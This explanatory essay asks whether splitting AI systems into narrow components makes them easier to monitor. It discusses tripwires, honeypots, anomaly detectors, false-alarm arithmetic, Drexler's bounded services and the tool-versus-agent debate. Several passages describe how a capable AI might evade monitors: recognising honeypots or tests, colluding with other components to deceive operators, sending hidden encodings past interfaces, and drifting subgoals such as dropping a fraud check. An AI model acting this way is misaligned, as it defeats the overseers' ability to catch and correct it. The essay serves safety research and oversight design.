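# Does splitting an AI system into narrow components make it easier to monitor?

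## Components, monitors and alarms: the basic ideas

An AI system can be a general-purpose agent, a single system that plans and carries out many kinds of task towards a goal. It can also be made up of several components, each with its own task, inputs, outputs and permissions. Engineers call this division of work decomposition. Either a designer settles it in advance, or one component, the orchestrator, breaks a job into pieces at run time and assigns them to the others.

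Software engineers have long split programs into parts to make them easier to build and repair. Some AI safety researchers hope that splitting AI systems into narrow parts will also make them easier to monitor. This hope appears, for instance, in Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. Whether narrow parts are easier to monitor depends a good deal on what a monitor has to look at and how many of its alarms are real.

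### One invoice system, built twice

Suppose a company wants to automate its supplier invoices. In the first version, it gives one general-purpose agent access to the mailbox, the order database, the policy handbook and the payment system, and tells it to deal with whatever comes in. The agent opens an invoice, looks things up in the order that seems useful, pays or questions the invoice, and writes to the supplier.

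In the second version, five components do the same work. One reads the invoice and turns it into a record of supplier, items, amount and bank account. Another matches that record to a purchase order, a third checks company policy, a fourth proposes a payment, and the last writes to the supplier. Each has only the permissions its task requires, so the component that writes to the supplier cannot access the payment system.

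Either version leaves a trajectory, the ordered record of a system's steps, messages and tool calls in one run. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep such systems running, starts from the metrics, logs and traces that any online service produces and adds two kinds of data. The first is the model's internal activity, which a monitor can read if the operator hosts the model. The second is checkpoints, snapshots of memory and environment that let an operator roll a run back to an earlier state.

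All of that is also available for a single agent. The five-part version adds interfaces, which are points where information passes between components and an operator can record or restrict it.

| What a monitor can record | One general-purpose agent | Five components |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The invoice and everything the agent chose to look up | A separate, limited input for each component |
| Intermediate results | Whatever the agent happens to write down | A record in a fixed format at each of four hand-overs |
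| Tool calls | One mixed stream to mail, orders and payments | Five streams, each with a short list of permitted calls |
| Written reasoning, if any | One account of the whole invoice | Five fragments, none of which covers the whole invoice |
| Model internals, if the operator hosts the model | Activity across all the tasks together | Activity on one task at a time |

Wang and colleagues' running example, a refund service, shows how an interface can help locate a fault. In the sample log, a policy agent approves a refund and passes on a field called "reason" where the next step expects a "refund reason code". A format warning appears at the hand-over. About a third of a second later, the refund call fails in a different component, the one that operates the tools, so anyone who looked only at the crash would start repairing the wrong component.

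### Where the split falls

A designer can split a system into separate programs or agents, into separately trained models, or into parts of one network. People call all three "modular", but a monitor can observe quite different things in each.

The invoice example splits the system between programs or agents, which is the kind of split that Wang and colleagues survey. People can read the messages, and the permissions really limit what each component can do. But all five components may call the same foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers adapt to many tasks) with different instructions, in which case they all share any flaw in that model.

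If the components are separately trained models, the invoice reader might have been trained only on scanned documents, in which case it would be unable to negotiate with a supplier. A general model with a narrow prompt would still have that ability and would lack only the instruction to use it. The hand-overs look the same in both cases, so a monitor at the interface could not distinguish the two.

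Training might encourage particular groups of units within one network to handle particular tasks. These groups still pass information to each other, but it consists of arrays of numbers, which a monitor needs interpretability tools to understand. An operator also cannot withdraw a permission at the boundary between groups the way they could revoke a password. Evidence about one way of splitting a system does not automatically apply to the others.

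### Three monitoring tools

A tripwire is a condition that should never occur in normal work. Designers define it in advance, and it triggers an alarm or a stop if it occurs. The component that reads invoices, for example, should never call the payment system. If it does, the run halts, whatever the reason for the call.

The word "tripwire" was already used in computer security. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a program that monitors a file system for unauthorised or unexpected changes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom established the term in AI safety with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where tripwires are one of four ways to limit what a powerful AI can do. A summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes his three types. Behavioural tripwires are detectors placed around a confined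 AI to catch escape attempts. Ability tripwires are regular tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI's skills grow too fast or approach a threshold. Content tripwires respond to suspicious changes in the system's internal processing, such as a change in how it represents its final values. Bostrom thought all three were most useful during development. He doubted they would work against a very advanced system, which might find a way round them, and he worried that impatient developers would undermine them.

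Bostrom also paired tripwires with honeypots, which are baits that tempt a misbehaving system into revealing itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on AI systems that only answer questions, describes a similar idea. It rates honeypots as important early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise the trap.

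In a second current meaning, used by Carnegie Endowment (2024), a "tripwire" is a level of capability that obliges the developer to act under an "if-then commitment" once a model reaches it. This is close to Bostrom's ability type. It concerns what a model could do, whereas the invoice tripwire concerns what a component is doing during a run.

A prediction check compares an output with the answer expected from a specification, a model or a second component. Suppose a purchase order lists 40 chairs at €85 each, which comes to €3,400, and the payment component proposes €4,300. The check needs an independent source for the expected figure, but it doesn't need to work out that two digits were swapped. Where no specification exists, a second system can supply the expected answer. In the version the Oracle AI paper proposes, several slightly different systems that cannot communicate answer the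 same question, so a lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one.

An anomaly detector learns what is normal and flags what departs from it, without needing a list of known faults. The record or model of normal behaviour is its baseline. Suppose a supplier has billed between €2,000 and €2,600 every month for three years, and then an invoice for €9,800 arrives with a new bank account. The invoice breaks no rule and its arithmetic may be correct, but the detector flags it because the supplier has never sent one like it.

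All three tools resemble older methods in intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that looks for break-ins. Beznosov's (2012) university lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, distinguish between rules for what should never happen, specifications of correct operation, and statistical models that learn what is normal. The "never" rules usually raise very few false alarms, but they catch only what someone thought of beforehand. Learned models can adapt to each installation, but their alerts are hard to explain and their training set may be inadequate.

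The simplest learned model in the slides measures a quantity, such as network load, and raises an alert when a reading is more than two or three standard deviations from the average. If normal readings follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them fall within three standard deviations, so a threshold set there raises false alarms on the other 0.3%.

Detectors that learn sequences have a different weakness. They can accept a sequence that makes no sense as a whole if each step follows plausibly from the last. In Beznosov's toy example, a model that considers only the previous word is trained on "how is it going?" and "the sky is blue". It will then accept "how is blue", because each pair of neighbouring words has occurred before. A nonsensical invoice run can pass in the same way.

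### Counting hits and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of anomalous cases that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A ROC curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), points out that every such curve runs from the point where the monitor flags nothing to the point where it flags everything, and that random guessing gives the straight line between them. AUROC is the area under the curve. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

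AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are. Suppose a detector scores every anomalous case above 98% of normal cases but below the remaining 2%. Its AUROC is 0.98, which looks excellent. Yet if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of normal cases, the detector catches no anomalies, because any threshold low enough to catch one would also flag 2% of normal cases.

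How low the false positive rate has to be depends on how rare the bad cases are. Suppose the invoice system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1% (counting the harmful actions as the ones to catch). It flags 8 of the 10. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 normal actions. The operator receives about 1,008 alarms, of which 8 are real:

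share of real alarms = 8 / (8 + 1,000) ≈ 0.8%

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.001% | 8 | 10 | 44% |

When real problems are rare, perfect detection barely raises the chance that an alarm is real, but cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold raises it greatly. Reading "0.1% false positives" as "an alarm is almost certainly real" ignores how rare the problems are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

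Axelsson worked through the problem for a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, 20 of them belonging to intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, and that the anomaly detectors with published results at the time had false positive rates at least ten times too high. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the arithmetic holds wherever harmful events are this rare.

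People's reactions to false alarms add to the problem. Axelsson drew on studies of plant operators to argue that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) raises the same concern about monitors for AI agents, whose repeated false warnings can make users less willing to respond to the next one.

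Measured false-alarm rates for such monitors vary widely with the set-up. *Parallax* (2026), a paper on screening an agent's actions before they run, tested its monitor on 50 legitimate actions. In the strictest configuration, the monitor blocked 18 of them, or 36%. Most of those errors came from a classifier that had been trained to spot malicious text but was being used to judge file operations and emails. In the default configuration, which sends the troublesome action types to a second evaluator instead, the monitor blocked none.

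Zero false alarms in 50 normal cases is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, since a monitor with a true rate of 5% would produce that result about one time in thirteen. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 normal cases in a row without an alarm. Wang and colleagues tested their own detector on 96 runs, and it flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones. That is a good result for a controlled benchmark, but three quarters of the runs were faulty, so even a poor monitor's alarms would be mostly right.

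Figures from real use are scarcer. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's account of a monitor that covered tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level of severity. That is few enough for people to review. Nobody knows how many bad trajectories went unflagged, so the detection rate can't be calculated. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything that employees had separately reported, but that only checks it against failures people noticed.

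A monitor's error rate also depends on the unit used to measure it. A false positive rate of 0.1% per action becomes roughly 2% per invoice if each invoice takes 20 actions and the errors are independent. Comparing a monitor on a single agent with monitors on five components therefore means very little unless both rates use the same unit. How narrow scope changes the rates themselves is an empirical question.

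### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Even an anomaly detector with perfect scores finds only anomalies, which may not be faults. The €9,800 invoice may be a legitimate year-end order from a supplier that has just changed banks. The detector can also miss faults that were present from the start. For example, a mistake in the policy table could make the system pay a surcharge it does not owe on every invoice from the first day. The baseline would then include these payments, so the detector would not flag them.

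Wang and colleagues describe a reimbursement agent that classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and pays for it. The trace looks normal: the agent reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks policy and submits the payment, and every step completes successfully. Another of their cases is a medical scheduling agent that cancels a patient's appointment before it has secured a new one. Every call returns a success code there too, although a tripwire on the order of the two calls would catch it. (The survey defines an anomaly as anything that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion, so its detection figures measure how well a monitor finds failures, which is a different thing from finding rare behaviour.)

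An adversary can exploit the difference between unusual and harmful activity. Axelsson notes that an attacker may train an anomaly detector to classify illegitimate activity as normal. If a supplier overcharges by making each month's bill 2% higher than the last, its bills will double in about three years, and a detector that keeps updating its baseline may never raise an alarm.

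## The case for narrow components

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues for building advanced AI out of narrow parts. At the time, people in AI safety commonly pictured advanced AI as a single mind-like agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler thought this picture borrowed too much from models of human decision-makers and too little from engineering. Engineers build systems to perform tasks, and people value those systems for the service they provide, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft.

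He calls his alternative "comprehensive AI services". No single system has to do everything. The generality comes from the ability to develop new services as needed, which is itself a job that other services can do. Agents still exist, but as products with bounded tasks, such as driving a car. He argues that such a collection could cover the full range of human tasks at a superhuman level without any component whose job is to optimise the state of the world.

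A monitor needs to know what information a component has, roughly what it can do, and what it sends to other components. Although monitoring is only one of the report's themes, much of the report argues that designers can know these things even if nobody can read the component's internals.

### Information that never arrives

Neural networks turn numbers into other numbers, the encodings are often incomprehensible, and Drexler thinks it would be unwise to count on that changing. So he asks how much an operator can know about a system while treating each part as a black box.

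He first argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be absent from its internal state and outputs. A capable system can partly overcome this limit by inferring things that nobody told it, but he says no system could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that contains no language.

Suppose the component of the invoice system that writes to suppliers is a small model trained only on sample letters. For each letter, it receives one supplier's name, an invoice number and a decision to pay, query or reject. It can't reveal a rival supplier's prices because it never receives them. An operator can confirm this by reading the list of inputs, without examining the model's internals.

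The limit also applies to the whole system, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have. This holds even if the components encode their messages in a way that a monitor at an interface might fail to recognise. If the invoice reader and the policy checker developed a private shorthand, it could still carry only what those two components had received or could infer. An operator can find the most that any group of components could know by combining their inputs and asking what a clever reader could deduce from them.

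Designers can also limit what a component remembers. Digital systems can separate doing a task from learning across tasks, so a component that processes invoices can start each one from the same fixed state, while any learning happens elsewhere under supervision. A component that forgets each invoice can't develop a plan over a thousand of them, unless it can store notes somewhere, and its past behaviour is a fair guide to its later behaviour.

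The requirement that information be absent from training is hard to meet. A model trained only on scanned invoices might meet it, but a foundation model with a short prompt does not, because its training data covered most subjects. Restricting its inputs at run time limits only the information it has about the current case.

Drexler accepted that some tasks need broad knowledge. A good translator, for example, has to understand sport, technical subjects, cultural references and human motives. For such tasks he relied on a different restriction, training the system for one job. A translation system turns text in one language into text in another, however much it knows about the world.

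### Why spare abilities might disappear

Drexler argues that stronger optimisation for a bounded task reduces the danger from an AI system, although people who worry about AI often expect it to do the opposite. Features that suit a system to one job get in the way of others, just as the features that let a bus carry many passengers keep it from setting a land speed record. Abilities that an AI system doesn't need for its task take up model capacity, training time and computation. If developers take this into account when they choose between versions, they will reject the ones with spare abilities. He says optimised components will have no resources left over to think about world domination.

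A simple formula shows what this argument needs. Suppose developers pick the version of a component with the highest score:

score = performance on the task − a × resources used − b × unwanted side effects

If a and b are both zero, a version that can also write malware scores as well as one that can't. As a rises, any ability that uses resources without improving performance lowers the score. Developers can set the weight higher than the real cost of electricity to eliminate abilities they don't want, including the ability to model and plan for things outside the task.

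The task also has to be limited in space, time and scope. "Propose a payment for this invoice" meets this condition, unlike "Maximise the money in our account", where more optimisation would make the outcome worse. Drexler gives a similar example of a system trained by reinforcement learning, with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on falling share prices and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid.

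This argument is weaker than the one about missing information. A missing input limits a component regardless of what its developers find profitable, whereas optimisation removes spare abilities only if developers train each component for its own task and penalise it for its size. If renting one large general model for every task is cheaper, developers have an economic reason not to build narrow components. Even on Drexler's account, optimisation rules out only hidden activity that uses a lot of resources and is irrelevant to the job, so a bad habit that uses few resources could survive.

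### Watching which services a system calls

Penalising a component's size can also move abilities out of it and into places where an operator can see them being used. Suppose a delivery planner has access to a good route-finding service throughout its training. If developers penalise size, the planner will not develop its own route-finding, because calling the service lets it stay smaller. It must then send a request each time it needs a route, and a monitor can log those requests. Developers can therefore build a system whose traffic people can follow, even if nobody can interpret the parts themselves.

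Drexler proposes monitoring an AI system by tracking which services it calls, which he describes as a kind of "mind reading". If all the available services were laid out on a map, with related tasks close together, different jobs would produce different patterns of calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. If it called services for synthesising neurotoxins that could be delivered in food, that might trigger a warning. The monitor would not need to understand the chemistry or how the planner represents its plans.

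An operator could set this up as a tripwire, with a list of services that the food planner must never call, or as an anomaly detector that learns which services the planner usually calls and scores each new call by its distance from them. The map might then help with false alarms. A first call to a fish-freezing service would get a low score because it is close to services the planner uses every day, while a call for neurotoxin synthesis would get a high one.

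Some cases would still be awkward, such as a food-safety check that has a good reason to consult a toxicology service. The scheme also fails if the planner can work out the synthesis without the outside service, because it then makes no call and the footprint looks normal.

Drexler suggests testing the components themselves with a second model. An operator trains the second model to perform some task using only the first model's internal activity. If the second model can recognise images from that activity, the activity must contain image information, and if it can't, the information probably isn't there. In the invoice system, an opercould use this test to check whether the policy checker keeps track of a supplier's nationality, which should have no bearing on its decisions. The method assumes that the internals are hard to read but not deliberately disguised.

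Drexler presents these measures as options for developers to choose from as they learn which kinds of system fail. He explicitly does not claim that any one of them is necessary or sufficient.

### Rival versions and smaller tasks

Developers can also test components separately. Drexler gives the example of a model that predicts human preferences. Developers can test it alone or in several settings, without wondering whether it is answering strategically on behalf of a larger agent that might have reasons to deceive them. If they keep the component fixed, they can reuse it and its test record in another system.

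Developers can also build several versions of a component and have them compete or check each other's work. Engineers on complex projects already compare rival proposals, send them for independent review and ask a "red team" to attack them, all of which requires people who are independent of each other. A prediction check that uses a second component also requires independence, because two components that make the same mistake will agree on the wrong answer. Drexler thinks a world of AI services would naturally produce diverse systems. He contrasts this with a common argument that highly capable general agents would share knowledge and objectives and so behave almost as one, which means that adding more of them would add few real checks.

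He uses engineering design to show how a large task can be divided. One component interacts with the client and turns sketches and remarks into an informal concept. Another turns the concept into a formal specification. A core process then generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores the results, and stores useful designs in a shared library. Designs go through further screening before anyone builds them.

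Each hand-over gives a monitor something definite to inspect. A reviewer can compare the specification with what the client asked for and rerun the simulation to check the score. A single agent that designs bridges has to do the same work, and Drexler argues that putting the steps inside a black box hides them without making the job simpler.

He expects real systems to divide the work more finely than this, because the methods for designing a computer chip have little in common with those for aircraft structures or organic synthesis. Finer division should help an anomaly detector, because a request about organic synthesis is routine for a general engineering component but very odd for one that designs chips. He treats the degree of integration as a matter of convenience and doesn't argue for dividing as finely as possible. His reasons for keeping parts separate include easier fault-finding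 and clearer functions.

His 2023 essay, "The Open Agency Model", applies the same idea to systems that plan and act, using separate components to propose, evaluate and act. For invoices, that could mean one component drafts a payment, another judges the draft, and a third carries it out. A person or a monitor can then read the written plan and stop it before any money moves. In a single agent, all three steps might happen inside one model, with nothing to read until the payment has gone.

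### Why collusion might be fragile

These checks are not worth much if the proposing and evaluating components collude to deceive the operator. Drexler examines this possibility by assuming very capable question-answering systems that might have reasons to deceive, and asking which conditions would help or hinder them.

| Conditions that make collusion easier | Conditions that make it harder |
|---|---|
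| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| It succeeds even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | Their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| They meet repeatedly and can see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and most actions are hidden |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack common knowledge of their circumstances |

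He argues that ordinary good design produces the right-hand column. Developers want several proposals to improve the answer and several critics to catch mistakes. They can use fixed copies with no memory of earlier problems, and they have little reason to give a component information its task doesn't require. Any one critic can then expose a deception that all the others let pass.

Using several critics helps more when they fail on different cases. Suppose ten critics each have a 30% chance of exposing a particular deception. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. If all ten run on the same model and fail on the same cases, the chance remains 70%. Diversity also has a drawback when any objection stops the work, because each extra critic adds its own false alarms.

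A common objection is that superintelligent systems could collude without communicating, because each would deduce that the others existed and reason its way to the same plan. Drexler answers that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were specialised critics with opposing roles, and would conclude that collusion was risky or impossible. His argument is based on incentives, and he gives no experimental evidence for it. It also depends on developers building diverse systems and keeping their information separate.

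Drexler also concedes that some combinations of well-behaved components could produce unexpected harmful behaviour, although he thinks developers would find this easier to deal with than a self-modifying agent working against them. He sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects advanced services to make dangerous agents easier to build.

### The idea in the Singapore Consensus

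*Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities based on proposals that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed at a conference in April 2025. Its chapter on monitoring includes an entry on "modular, easily monitorable systems", which lists two possible benefits.

Narrow subsystems with no direct knowledge of each other should be less able to work out their situation and evade oversight. An agent that handles a whole invoice might notice that the supplier is fictional and the bank account is a dummy, and conclude that the job is probably a test. A component that only compares two lists of items sees much less of this evidence. It would also struggle to plan around a monitor if nothing in its inputs reveals that the monitor exists.

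The other benefit is that people can more easily monitor the information passing between subsystems. This is close to Drexler's argument about legible traffic. Tegmark and colleagues also want research into methods for having AI systems split complex tasks into simpler subtasks that are easier to monitor, a kind of decomposition Drexler did not emphasise. An operator would then have to trust, or check, the system that does the splitting.

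Tegmark and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited empirical work on how controllable different modular systems and monitoring arrangements are. An entry in a document like theirs shows that many researchers thought the idea worth studying, but it falls far short of showing that the idea works.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the next edition, came out in July 2026 with Casper and Mindermann among the lead writers. The monitoring section of its main report has no entry on modular systems and doesn't explain the change, so the omission is weak evidence that researchers lost confidence in the idea.

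Elsewhere in the main report, Casper and Mindermann mention building systems from smaller verified components as one route to AI that is "safe by design", but they say current methods in that area are neither common nor practical for frontier systems. They also recommend limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence where a task allows it. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures very well, has little autonomy or generality, and is easy to control.

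When they discuss teams of AI agents, they emphasize making the teams safe, which requires safe delegation, reliable communication, and avoiding cascading failures and weak links. A companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), auditability and the stability of multi-agent systems.

### Five claims to test

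The case for narrow components rests on five claims, each of which could be true for some systems and false for others.

1. Narrow components have narrower baselines. Their normal behaviour varies less than a general agent's, so an anomaly detector can catch more harmful cases at the same false positive rate. The claim fails if normal work on a narrow task is just as varied, or if harmful cases look like normal ones. A fair test would count errors per completed job.

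2. Their outputs are easier to check. A small task with a fixed format should more often have an expected answer that a specification or a second component can supply. The check adds little if the second component repeats the first one's mistakes, or if finding the expected answer takes as much work as the task.

3. They stay narrow. A component should lack abilities outside its task, and should go on lacking them after updates and when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. To test this, researchers need to try hard to get off-task behaviour out of a component, because ordinary use may never reveal it.

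4. Their internals are easier to read. A model with one job should have fewer kinds of internal activity for a monitor to learn, so departures should show up more clearly. A small model could still pack its information in ways that people find hard to interpret.

5. Their interactions are visible. A harmful plan that needs several components should have to cross an interface in a form that a monitor can recognise. Casper and Mindermann point out that some harmful tasks break down into subtasks that each look harmless, so a complete record of the traffic may not be enough.

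Much depends on whether components stay narrow. If a component gains new abilities, the baseline from its earlier behavior no longer describes it. It may also be able to do tasks itself that it once had to request from another component, and the monitor would no longer see those requests.

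## The case against relying on narrow components

Even if narrow, separate parts would be easier to monitor, developers might not build systems that way. The parts might also be less separate than they look, and whatever coordinates them might bring back the risks of a general-purpose agent. Splitting a system can also make it perform worse, and several research groups have measured by how much.

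### Competition favours agents

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues against a proposal similar to Drexler's. The proposal is to build "tool AIs", which work out answers and leave people to act on them. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tool AIs, partly because agents are faster and partly because they are more capable.

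The argument about speed is simple arithmetic. Suppose an invoice takes ten minutes to process, of which a person's approval takes two. However fast the software becomes, the approval still takes two minutes, so the company can never process invoices more than five times as fast as before:

maximum speed-up = 1 / share of time that stays fixed = 1 / 0.2 = 5

Gwern applies this rule, called Amdahl's law, to high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at best double the firm's speed. As the software improves, the supervisor accounts for more of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing them. People can also limit the quality of decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes increasingly decided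 games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

The capability argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose only to answer. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Acting also helps a system learn and reason, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to spend on a problem. An invoice reader that can request a sharper scan or look up the supplier's earlier bills should make fewer mistakes than one that must use whatever it receives. But the invoice reader was easy to monitor because it had few inputs and permissions, and each of these abilities adds more.

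The best reply is that a component can be an agent without being general. LessWrong's page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A component that pays approved invoices without asking anyone can meet that definition. An automatic check at an interface is also much faster than a person, so Amdahl's law is mainly a problem for designs in which people approve every step. A share trade can't wait an hour for a check, but many jobs can, such as paying an invoice due in thirty days.

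Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. I think this describes the incentives correctly, and it suggests that components will tend to widen gradually as people grant them more permissions for convenience. Drexler doesn't deny the danger from agents either. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online contribution to this debate, quotes him as saying that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated", and adds that anyone who can build a well-behaved general system could probably build a badly behaved one by the same methods. Narrow components therefore make monitoring easier only for developers who choose to use them.

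### One broad model can be cheaper than many narrow ones

When Drexler's report came out in 2019, developers had only recently begun to popularise fine-tuning language models, or training a general model a little further for a particular job. It was still natural to imagine a separate model for each task. Since then, developers have mostly built expensive foundation models and adapted each one cheaply to many jobs.

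Some made-up prices show why. Suppose a competent model for a single task costs $100 million to train from scratch. A foundation model costs $500 million, and each adaptation costs another $1 million. For n tasks, the totals in millions of dollars are:

separate models: 100n

one shared model: 500 + n

The shared model is cheaper from the sixth task onwards. For a hundred tasks it costs $600 million, whereas separate models cost $10 billion.

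This weakens two of Drexler's arguments. Developers can't easily limit what a component knows if it starts out as a foundation model, and services that descend from a handful of such models may lack the diversity he relied on for checks. (The concentration has one advantage for oversight, because a regulator would have only a few developers to deal with.)

Drexler answers that a component can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task, as in his translation example. Its inputs, outputs and permissions can also stay limited, and a monitor can still read what passes through its interfaces. This answer preserves much of his proposal, but the proposal then depends on how developers train and restrict the component rather than on what it knows. Whether a fine-tuned model stays within its task is an empirical question.

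Running costs also give developers a reason to specialise. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per invoice and a small specialised one costs 0.1 cents, but the small one costs $50,000 to build. The company recovers that money after about 5.6 million invoices, which a large payment processor might reach quickly and a small firm never would. Developers may therefore build narrow models for high-volume work and leave rare or unusual tasks to general ones. This makes monitoring harder, because rare tasks also provide the least data for a baseline.

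### Separate parts can depend on each other

Engineers met a version of this problem in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored knowledge as rules of the form "if A, then B". Supporters called these systems modular because a programmer could add or delete one rule without touching the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), a 1986 workshop paper posted online much later, argues that this claim confuses two properties.

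A system has syntactic modularity if the program still runs after someone adds or removes a rule without rewriting the others. It has semantic modularity if the other rules also remain as valid as before. Systems of strict logical rules generally have both, because a rule such as "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect" remains true whatever else the system contains. Systems of rules about uncertain evidence usually have only syntactic modularity.

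Heckerman and Horvitz use two urns to show that the weight of an observation can depend on what came before it. One urn contains one white ball and two black balls, and the other two white and one black. A person holds one of the urns, with equal odds, and draws balls without putting them back. If the first ball is black, a second black ball raises the probability that they hold the mostly black urn from two thirds to certainty. If the first ball is white, a black ball on the second draw raises that probability only from one third to one half.

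They state the condition for semantic modularity using the "certainty factor" of MYCIN, an early medical expert system. The factor CF measures how much a piece of evidence E changes belief in a hypothesis H. If e stands for everything else the system knows at the time, and ∅ for knowing nothing else, then a modular rule must satisfy:

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

Each piece of evidence must have the same effect whatever else the system knows. In simple cases, this requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other once the truth about H is fixed. With two urns, putting the balls back after each draw would make the draws independent in this way, but adding a third urn can make them dependent again. Heckerman and Horvitz conclude that very few practical problems meet the condition.

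The invoice system can fail in the same way. Suppose 100 invoices a year arrive with a new bank account, and 10 of them are fraudulent. A component that reads suppliers' notices clears 80 of the 90 honest changes. The payment component then receives the other 20 invoices, half of them fraudulent. If the company removes the notice reader, the payment component receives all 100. Every message still has the right format and the system runs, so it has syntactic modularity. But only one in ten of the payment component's "new account" alerts now points to a fraudulent invoice, down from one in two, although nobody has changed that component.

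A change elsewhere in the system can therefore make a component's baseline out of date. This affects anomaly detectors more than tripwires. A tripwire checks a strict rule, such as "The invoice reader never calls the payment system", which means the same thing whichever other components the company adds or removes.

Heckerman and Horvitz also offer a way to manage the dependence, using a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. In their example, Mr Holmes hears from his neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing, then hears on the radio about an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. Later he remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour owes him a prank. He needs to add only one arrow, from "April Fools" to "phone call", and reconsider how likely the call was, without changing his estimates about burglaries and earthquakes.

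An operator could keep a similar map of an AI system and, after each change, renew the baselines of the components whose inputs the change affects. If the operator removed the notice reader from the invoice system, the map would show that the payment component needed a new baseline. But the number of combinations to consider can double with each added yes-or-no influence, so ten influences can give 1,024. The map must also include influences that never appear as messages, such as a shared foundation model. If all five components use the same model, an update to it affects them all, and the operator has to test the whole system again.

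### The orchestrator takes on the general work

When nobody has planned a job in advance, some component may have to decide how to divide it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system can have more agency than any of its parts. In its example, one agent breaks up a task and gives a second agent a subgoal. The second agent chooses only how to reach that subgoal, but the pair together also chooses some of the goals.

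The person who set the original task still constrains the subgoals, but Miehling and colleagues argue that this constraint weakens as the chain grows. A manager might ask for suppliers to be paid on time. The orchestrator turns this into "clear the backlog by Friday". Another component turns that into "remove the main cause of delay", and a third identifies the cause as the second fraud check. Each step is a plausible reading of the one before, but the manager never asked anyone to drop a fraud check. If each hand-over independently had a 95% chance of preserving what the manager meant, ten hand-overs would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

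The orchestrator also has much of the breadth that the other components lack, because it needs to understand every part of the job to divide it well. It may have no direct access to the payment system, but it can send requests to the component that has it. A monitor that watches the narrow components closely but treats the orchestrator's work as merely administrative would neglect the part of the system that most resembles a general-purpose agent.

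It is also unclear who should monitor the subgoals. Miehling and colleagues point out that these systems will run too fast and at too large a scale for people to review everything, and that giving the job to another agent brings back the original problem. Their position paper, which draws on psychology, biology and other fields, gives reasons to expect control to weaken but doesn't measure how quickly this happens.

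Miehling and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, taken from the economics of contracts. No contract can cover every situation, so the parties also need to settle who decides in the situations it leaves out. Economists call this authority "residual control rights". Miehling and colleagues would leave urgent local decisions and well-defined routine ones to the agents, and reserve long-term strategy, new questions of value and irreversible risks for people. The invoice orchestrator could then reorder the queue by itself, but would need a person's approval to skip a check or widen a permission. They acknowledge that many small, low-risk decisions can still add up to a large one.

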